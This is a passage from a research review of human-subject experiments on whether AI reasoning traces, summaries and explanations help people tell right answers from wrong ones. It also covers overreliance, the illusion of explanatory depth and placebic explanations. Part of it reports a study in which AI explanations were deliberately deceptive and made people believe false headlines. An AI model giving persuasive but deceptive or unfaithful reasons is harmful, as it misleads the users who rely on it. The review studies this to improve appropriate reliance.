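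The chess study comes closest to teaching the model's own method, because the researchers chose the positions using AlphaZero's internal activity. But they scored only the grandmasters' moves, counting a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. A grandmaster could find the same move for different reasons, or could learn to guess what AlphaZero would play without seeing why the move is strong.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they were not simply guessing. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the final phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. One player, working on a concept that values space over material, rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because a rook reply seemed to keep Black's extra material. AlphaZero's analysis continued past that reply and treated the rook as misplaced. The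 player had considered the right move but judged the resulting position differently from AlphaZero.

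## Do displayed reasons help people reject wrong answers?

The last of the five tests is whether displayed reasons help people reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones. A grandmaster who disagrees with AlphaZero about a chess move is probably wrong, but people who use other AI systems can't assume the system is right, and they often lack the knowledge to check its answer. For example, when a chatbot prices the coat at £35, someone who doesn't know how successive discounts work has only the displayed reasons to go on.

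### Three measures of reliance

To test this, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accept. Three rates matter:

- the share of correct answers that people accept;
- the share of wrong answers that people accept, which measures overreliance;
- the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

In the invented example below, readers judge 100 answers, half of them wrong, with no reasons or with one of two displays.

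| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | Right judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 55 | 45% | 55 |
| Display A | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75 | 47% | 55 |
| Display B | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 55 | 27% | 75 |

Compared with readers who see no reasons, readers with Display A accept 20 more answers but make no more correct judgments, while readers with Display B accept the same number and make 20 more correct judgments. A survey that measured only trust in the system would therefore make Display A look better and would not show the benefit of Display B. The useful measure is discrimination, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. It is ten percentage points with no reasons, ten with Display A and 50 with Display B.

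The third rate depends heavily on how often the system is right. If 90 of the 100 answers were correct and readers with Display A behaved the same way, they would accept 72 right answers and seven wrong ones. Only 9% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, although they would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. We can therefore compare this rate between displays only if the system is equally accurate with each.

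### Older explanation tools and clinicians

Concern about overreliance predates chatbots. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, as showing that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations whether or not the system was right. Similarly, in the apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how the model worked were no better at noticing a large mistake.

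Some clinical studies can't show whether displayed reasons help people reject wrong answers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI system's advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In a study like that, anything that makes people agree with the system raises their accuracy, even if it would also make them follow bad advice.

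Other studies report only overall accuracy. A literature review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The heat maps may have made no difference, or they may have improved accuracy on scans the AI read correctly and reduced it on the others, but the averages don't show which. The review counted this study among the more reliable ones, and rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

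### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues tested the kinds of text that chatbots now display. They assigned 25 high school graduates to each of five conditions. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of text, either the raw trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. The table gives the published rates and the discrimination calculated from the first two.

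| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

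In the paper, people who saw raw traces accepted many more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones. Overall, they judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same figure as for people who saw arguments both for and against. These results don't support the abstract's claims that traces, like post-hoc explanations, are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments for and against genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

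The introduction says traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with no explanation. But the paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and that share was highest when people saw no explanation. A footnote acknowledges this and attributes it to the participants' limited knowledge. The introduction's claim fits post-hoc explanations better than traces, because people who saw post-hoc explanations accepted slightly more wrong answers, though their acceptance of correct answers rose by more.

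All these differences are uncertain. The tables have no significance tests or margins of error, and each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. By a rough calculation from the published rates, acceptance of correct answers was higher with traces and with post-hoc explanations than in the answer-only group, in each case by just enough to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers with arguments for and against, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be due to chance, and none of the gains in discrimination reaches the threshold either. The calculation also makes the differences look more certain than they are, because it ignores the number of comparisons and treats one person's eight judgments as if they came from eight people.

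Showing users arguments for and against an answer is still a promising idea. Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, in which an editor reads about a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding on it. They gave DeepSeek V3 the problem and R1's answer, and asked for up to 250 words on each side. In one example, R1 solved an integral correctly. The argument for its answer works through the solution. The argument against it mostly lists mistakes that someone might make, such as a wrong sign that would lead to option B instead of A, and doesn't identify a mistake in the answer. A reader who can't do the integral might notice that these objections are hypothetical and accept the answer. If the answer were wrong, the argument against it might include the error.

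But invented objections could unsettle people who already know the answer. Before seeing R1's answer to each problem, participants reported whether they could solve it. The table shows how often their judgments were right.

| Participant's report | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
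| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

These subgroups are smaller than the full groups, so individual figures in the table are weak evidence. The broad pattern is still plausible. People who knew the answer did best without distractions, and the others generally did better with something to read.

Participants also said whether the displayed text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations but only 56.5% of the raw traces. However, DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations from the problem and the answer alone, without seeing R1's reasoning, and participants had no way to know this.

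People also accepted the answer more often when they found the trace helpful (86.7% of the time) than when they found it unhelpful (35.6%), but their judgments were right less often (55.8% versus 66.7%). Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, which a tidy summary might remove. This may be because R1's traces become more muddled on problems it can't solve, which fits Jose's finding that hard questions produced the most illegible text.

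### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on general knowledge. The 308 participants each answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. The researchers prepared Theta's responses by asking ChatGPT to justify a given answer, whether or not it was correct. Some responses also linked to three web pages. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

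| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any support, people accepted more of the wrong answers than the right ones, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

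An explanation on its own raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. Kim and colleagues treat this as increased reliance on both and do not report a significant difference between the two effects. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.2 points but lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between those effects was significant.

Which display is best depends on how accurate the system is. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people who saw only sources got 52.6% of the questions right, compared with 51.5% for explanations with sources and 47.7% for explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have got 74.2% right with explanations and sources, 72.1% with explanations alone and 69.2% with sources alone. A developer with a very accurate system could therefore add explanations,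 see users' accuracy rise, and not notice that users had become worse at catching the system's remaining mistakes.

Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, they said they would ask one 65.3% of the time if it gave no support for its answer, and 27.6% of the time if it gave an explanation. With an explanation, their average confidence in their own answers rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, even though those answers were more often wrong.

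Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who had sources found the right answer in 37.0% of the cases where they opened a link and 24.2% of those where they didn't. Some of that gap may come from more careful people choosing to click. Even after opening a link, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which users can't always expect. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might only make a wrong answer look more credible.

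Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, Theta answered yes, but gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, so Brazil's share is about half. These three show how an explanation can help, because each one gave readers the facts they needed to reject the answer. Noticing the contradictions took no specialist knowledge, but participants still accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance and involved only three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

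### Persuasive reasons for false claims

An explanation also comes with a verdict, and people might just be following the verdict. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the reason from that of the verdict. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the other also saw a reason. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

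A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, and both additional effects were significant. The reason therefore increased the harm from the wrong verdict by a little under half.

The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it may not mean that the deceptive explanations were better arguments. If someone rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that novelty or emotional content may have made the deceptive explanations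 more persuasive.

People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly better at resisting the wrong feedback. Those who said they trusted AI were more easily swayed by wrong verdicts, but their trust did not significantly change the extra effect of an explanation. People did find explanations less credible when the researchers had judged that the claims in them, even if true, would not support the verdict.

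GPT-3, which wrote the explanations, is several generations old, but the researchers ranked and checked its output and kept only some of it, so the explanations were better than its typical ones. The researchers also had to decide which statements were true, which is easy to get wrong. An earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), covers a larger experiment that included trivia. One of its printed examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The published results come from the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

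### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

Readers might do better if they could at least tell when an explanation is bad. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this on moral judgments. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a situation, along with a model's judgment of whether the behaviour was acceptable and its reasoning. The researchers started with sound reasoning and then damaged some of it by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description.

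| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with judgment (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing a step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradictory | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants noticed most contradictions and invented details, and trusted the model less when these were present. They missed about 60% of the omissions, which are hard to notice because the reader has to know what should have been there. Omissions also had only small effects on agreement and trust. The researchers found that omissions were the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six models, so people were worst at noticing the flaw they are most likely to encounter.

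Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and people who agreed with the judgment were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues conclude that people who like a verdict don't examine the reasoning behind it. But finding an error could also have led participants to disagree with the judgment, since they answered the question about errors first. That question also prompted them to consider whether there was an error, and an ordinary chat has no such prompt.

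The researchers also varied the wording, from hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" to phrases such as "without doubt". Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one reduced the odds of someone reporting an error by about 39%, but it had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. The estimate includes people who read sound reasoning, so some of the reduction may have come from fewer false alarms.

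Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found that the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning affected how often people accepted its answers. Their 68 participants each saw answers to six factual questions, with reasoning that was either correct or flawed. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, 91% when it had no such sentence, and 84% when the sentence expressed doubt. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

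The two studies may have reached different results because they conveyed confidence differently. Sun and colleagues put it in a separate sentence and showed every participant all three versions, which made the contrast hard to miss. Park and colleagues changed words within the reasoning and showed each participant only one version. In both experiments the researchers added the confidence themselves, so readers couldn't use it to judge whether the answer was right. Neither study tested certainty statements that tracked the system's real accuracy, which could be useful.

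In the study by Sun and colleagues, people accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The gap may mean that people rejected some correct answers, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. In the paper's example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its reasoning first places Miami in California and then on the Atlantic. Someone who rejected that answer because of the reasoning would have rejected a correct one. One participant described becoming more wary when the final answer seemed right but the reasoning didn't match it.

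### How often people question an answer

Participants in these experiments had to consider every answer, but in ordinary use people can carry on without doing so. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined what users did next in 98,007 real conversations, most of them with ChatGPT or similar chatbots. These came from two public collections: ShareChat, whose users chose to share their conversations, and WildChat, whose users agreed to have theirs recorded.

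The researchers found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of them, either by asking for support ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it. In the other 71.3%, they continued without showing any doubt.

That second figure doesn't measure overreliance, because the study didn't determine which answers were right, and moving on from a correct answer is usually sensible. Some users may also have checked the answer elsewhere, or doubted it without saying so. The data also exclude the final answer in each conversation, because nobody replied to it. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it had marked as requests for support or disputes. Nobody measured how many such replies the model missed, so the true share could be higher than 28.7%.

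Users also questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations raise the average, so in many others users probably questioned far fewer than 28.7% of answers.

The study can't show whether displayed reasoning makes people more critical. When an answer came with a reasoning trace, the balance between disputing it and asking for support leaned towards disputing in ShareChat and towards asking for support in WildChat. The collections differ in their users, their models and what they preserve, any of which could explain the opposite results.

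The records suggest that users seldom have the form of help that worked best against wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, since only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. A search for phrases that appeal to research, experts or some other authority flagged 31.9% of the answers, although a small check suggested that about a third of those matches were mistaken. Users may have seen more links than the records contain, because the collections did not always preserve the sources an app displayed.

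## Why do people feel they understand more than they do?

Users may leave most answers unquestioned partly because they think they already understand them. Psychologists were studying this kind of mistake long before chatbots, and they call one form of it the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can, and they usually find out when they try. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to explain what the slider does to the teeth.

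### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. According to a later paper, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants went through five steps:

1. They learned a seven-point scale for rating their own understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
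3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, setting out how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of how something works higher before they had to explain it than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain this illusion of understanding.

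*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. If they can name the parts of a system, they assume they know how the parts work together. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether the name of a capital city is right. And most people rarely practise explaining complicated things. The first two causes seem especially relevant to a reasoning trace, because the steps are on the screen and already have names.

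People may also answer an easier question than the one they face. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know how to get good answers from it and mistake this for knowing how it produces them.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, also gave lower ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Explaining may therefore make people more modest in general, although researchers long assumed that it lowers ratings by revealing gaps in people's knowledge of what they are explaining. A drop in someone's rating is weak evidence that they have found a particular gap, so researchers also need to test what the person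 can do.

### Ratings and predictions for a loan program

Chromik and colleagues did both with a program that estimates the risk that a borrower will miss a loan payment. The program, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees and used seven facts about each applicant. Participants saw 16 applications in a spreadsheet-like table. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, calculated how much each fact raised or lowered the risk. For one applicant, having three or more dependents took seven percentage points off a starting risk of 32%.

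The researchers ran the study with 40 people supervised by a moderator and 107 people working alone online. Participants explored the table, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model made its predictions, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw their results. Before this, the online group had looked at only the predictions. After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how much each value counted and how the values interacted.

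| Average rating after... | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better, but the group then predicted only 2.66 of the eight answers correctly, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The supervised group predicted 2.85 correctly. By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanations.

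Writing an explanation significantly lowered the ratings only in the supervised group, who spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes in the online group. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects the illusion only if people put in the effort. The moderator's presence may also have made people more modest.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of how they went wrong. They tended to turn striking cases into rules, such as one that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, which left out the effect of other factors such as gender. Each explanation covered one applicant, and participants found it hard to tell which cases were typical of the model.

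The study can't show whether the explanations made the illusion worse, because no group took the prediction test without seeing them. The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 could also come from spending more time with the table. Almost anyone would lower their rating after learning they got only a third of the questions right.

There is less evidence about chatbots. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion, but it is a conference poster and so only light evidence. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know anything they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, which could explain such an effect.

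### Law school problems with and without traces

A larger experiment measured a related kind of overconfidence, in how many problems people thought they had solved. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, a law school admission test. In one problem, people read Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and chose which of five statements was most like it.

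Participants had to consult an AI model at least once on each of ten problems, and could ask as many further questions as they liked. The model answered five of the problems correctly. One group saw only its answers, one saw a full reasoning trace before each answer, and one saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer. At the end, participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
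|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and excitement (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

People who saw summaries solved about as many problems as people who saw only answers, but they trusted the AI more and found it more interesting to use. People who saw full traces also trusted it more, although they solved significantly fewer problems.

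The trace may not have caused the lower scores. GPT-5, which the other two groups used, doesn't reveal its full traces, so the full-trace group used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. That group also had to press a button to see the model's answer. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but one model could still have written more clearly or answered follow-up questions better. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped people by giving them a chance to think before they saw the answer.

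The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. But after every problem, people who saw summaries also had to rate how useful the reasoning was, which could have affected how much they trusted the AI.

All three groups believed they had solved about eight problems, and the small differences between their estimates were not significant, so the results don't show that displayed reasoning made people think they had done better. The full-trace group overestimated by more because they solved fewer problems and didn't notice. In every group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10. Their confidence, on a 100-point scale, was only about five to seven points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

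In the full-trace group, 35% of participants said they had mainly taken the AI's answers, 31% had used the trace as a guide, and 21% had worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. One participant who used the trace as a guide wrote that the model "guided me step by step" and increased their confidence. Others found the traces too long, and one asked the model to "dumb it down".

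### Easy reading

One possible cause of the illusion is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. If a text is easy to read, people may take that as a sign that they have understood it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar problem with teaching videos, where viewers assume that they understand the underlying mechanism because they understand what they can observe. Readers of a trace may likewise assume that they know how the model works because they can follow the sentences.

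Fernandes and colleagues favour this account, but their evidence for it is indirect. Participants who found the AI more interesting and exciting also overestimated their scores more, and trust explained little beyond that. But something can be exciting without being easy to read. Participants also gave these ratings after the task, so those who thought they had done well may have rated the AI more highly for that reason. A separate rating of clarity and ease of use is probably closer to fluency, and it did not differ significantly between the summary group and the group who saw only answers.

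Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026) suggested two other mechanisms in an earlier workshop paper with the same title, which was based on preliminary results. A long trace might leave people with too little attention to evaluate it, or it might draw them towards the model's conclusion before they form their own. The full results don't support the first mechanism, since participants in all three groups reported about the same workload, although people may not notice that they are overloaded. The second has not been tested.

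Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate after reading GPT-4's explanations. The fluency of the explanations could account for that, and so could simply having been given a reason. A better test of fluency would give people the same reasoning in easier and harder wording, at the same length, and measure both how well they thought they understood it and how well they actually understood it.

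### Reasons without content

People sometimes respond to being given a reason even if it contains no information. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the researcher said only "because I have to make copies".

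Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried this with a simulated diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

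| People in each group of ten who... | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Because the groups were so small, the researchers describe the results without testing their significance. Still, eight people felt they understood how an algorithm worked when the app had told them almost nothing about it.

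The experiment has two weaknesses apart from its size. First, the real explanations contained little more than the empty ones. One said only that the algorithm would take the user's diet goal into account for the plan and its nutritional values. Second, the empty explanation for the meals promised that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother. They may have been responding to that promise rather than to the word "since" that followed it.

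Bad explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to decide whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI system. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which were meant to be plausible without reflecting how the system worked. They followed the AI less often than people who saw no explanation, and participants generally preferred their own intuition. Perhaps the two studies differ because more people have opinions about pop songs than about how to calculate a meal plan.

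Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise they can't tell whether trust increases because of what an explanation contains or just because one is present. The study of law school problems had no such comparison, so its summaries might have raised trust just as much if they had contained nothing useful.

### Phrases that sound like thinking

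Traces often contain phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check", which people use when they change their minds. A reader may picture a careful person who has noticed a problem and gone back to look. Kambhampati and colleagues object to describing traces as thinking partly because a model can produce these words without checking anything.

These phrases may plausibly increase trust, but there is little evidence that they do. Fernandes and colleagues recommend removing rhetorical features and cues that imply human-like reasoning, but they didn't test the effect. Full traces raised trust no more than summaries did, so there is no sign that the conversational style of a raw trace is especially persuasive, although the two groups used different models. Park and colleagues varied how confident the reasoning sounded, but that doesn't show the effect of a phrase like "wait", which expresses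 doubt.

Removing the phrases could also remove information. Bogdan and colleagues found that expressions of doubt sometimes mark a real change of direction, but the wording may not show which ones do, as in Du and colleagues' geometry trace. An experiment could show people the same trace with and without these phrases, then ask them whether the model had checked its work and whether its answer was right.

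### What expertise changes

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found in *Interpreting Interpretability* that the illusion also affects people who build models, so it doesn't come only from a lack of technical knowledge. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two tools for explaining it. One tool was SHAP. The other displayed a generalised additive model, which is simple enough for people to plot each feature's effect separately. Each participant also received a printed tutorial.

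The researchers had planted several common faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, so that the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed this, even though the researchers had asked them about the relationship between age and income. The researchers had also split one type of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt.", and only one participant identified the duplication. Participants did better on a more general question: ten of the 11 recognised that data from 1994 might no longer suit a current model.

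Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur and colleagues report that people trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced visualisations. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. The researchers followed up these findings by surveying 197 data scientists.

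The researchers saw less of this misplaced trust among the more experienced data scientists. The session with 11 people had no group working without the tools, so we can't tell from it whether the tools made anyone worse at finding faults. The participants may have found even fewer faults without the tools.

People who said they thought carefully didn't judge their scores more accurately either. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with AI. Those who reported doing so more tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). People who overrate their scores may also overrate their habits, so this result is weak evidence about people who really do monitor their thinking.

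### Understanding the model, and the model's understanding

Seeing a model's reasoning encourages readers to conclude both that they understand the model and that the model understands the problem. Either can be true without the other. A shopper who works out that a chatbot adds successive discounts together has understood something about the chatbot, even though its method is wrong. Another chatbot might price every coat correctly by a method that none of its users could describe.

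The first conclusion usually rests on a feeling. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper that draws on Keil's experiments, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that people often have one without the other. Someone who reads the coat trace may well have a sense of understanding, because each line follows from the one before. But this shows only that they can follow an argument about discounts, and the model may have reached £36 another way. In the study by Palod and colleagues, most of the post-hoc explanations gave readers a sense of understanding, even though a different model had written them.

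Readers have to use their understanding of the model to find out whether it is right, for example by predicting the model's answers in new cases. Chromik's participants were still fairly confident after making their predictions, and lost much of that confidence only when they saw how many were wrong. Chatbots normally don't give users this kind of feedback.

The second conclusion has a different weakness: it generalises from a single case. Someone who understands a problem in Alison Hills's sense can also handle similar ones, but a trace shows the model handling only one. The same trace could come from a model that always applies discounts one after another, or from one that would add the percentages if the shop offered a third discount.

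When a pupil explains successive discounts clearly, a teacher can reasonably expect the pupil to get the next question right. This expectation is less safe with a language model. For instance, GPT-5.2's choices in the car dilemma didn't follow the principle it had stated. To judge whether a model understands a kind of problem, a user would need to see its answers to a range of cases and know which were right.

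People judge a system's ability partly by whether its reasons make sense to them. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested this with an image classifier in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. How meaningful the explanations were to people affected how accurate they thought the system was, regardless of the accuracy they had seen while using it. When the explanations were weak, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. Someone who judges a system only by its explanations could therefore reject a reliable one because its reasons look strange, or trust an unreliable one because its reasons look sensible.

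## Which ways of showing reasoning help readers check it?

A reason can look sensible without giving the reader any way to check the answer. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because an argument the system never used can still show that its answer is right.

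If a system reports only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the system also draws its route, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. A diagnosis is harder to check. If a system reports lung cancer and highlights the part of the scan that influenced it most, a highlight outside the lung would be a reason to doubt the diagnosis. But a highlight on a shadow inside the lung doesn't settle whether the shadow is a tumour, so the doctor still has to read the scan.

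Even a route drawn through a maze has limits. If it crosses a wall, the system's reason is bad, but the maze may still have another way out. To check which of three exits is nearest, a reader would need the shortest route to each, not just a route to one.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the system did better than either people or the system alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw the system's answers and confidence without explanations. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Written rationales appear in both groups, for example, so another reader might have classified the explanations differently.

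### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea with mazes. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI system whose accuracy was usually 80%. Whenever its suggestion was wrong, the route it gave went through a wall.

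The researchers varied the costs and benefits in four ways:

- Size of the maze. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 × 50, which are slow to solve by hand.
- Form of the explanation. When the researchers wrote the route out in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than when they highlighted it. The words were no better than no explanation.
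- Visibility of the mistake. In one version, the route turned blue after it passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.
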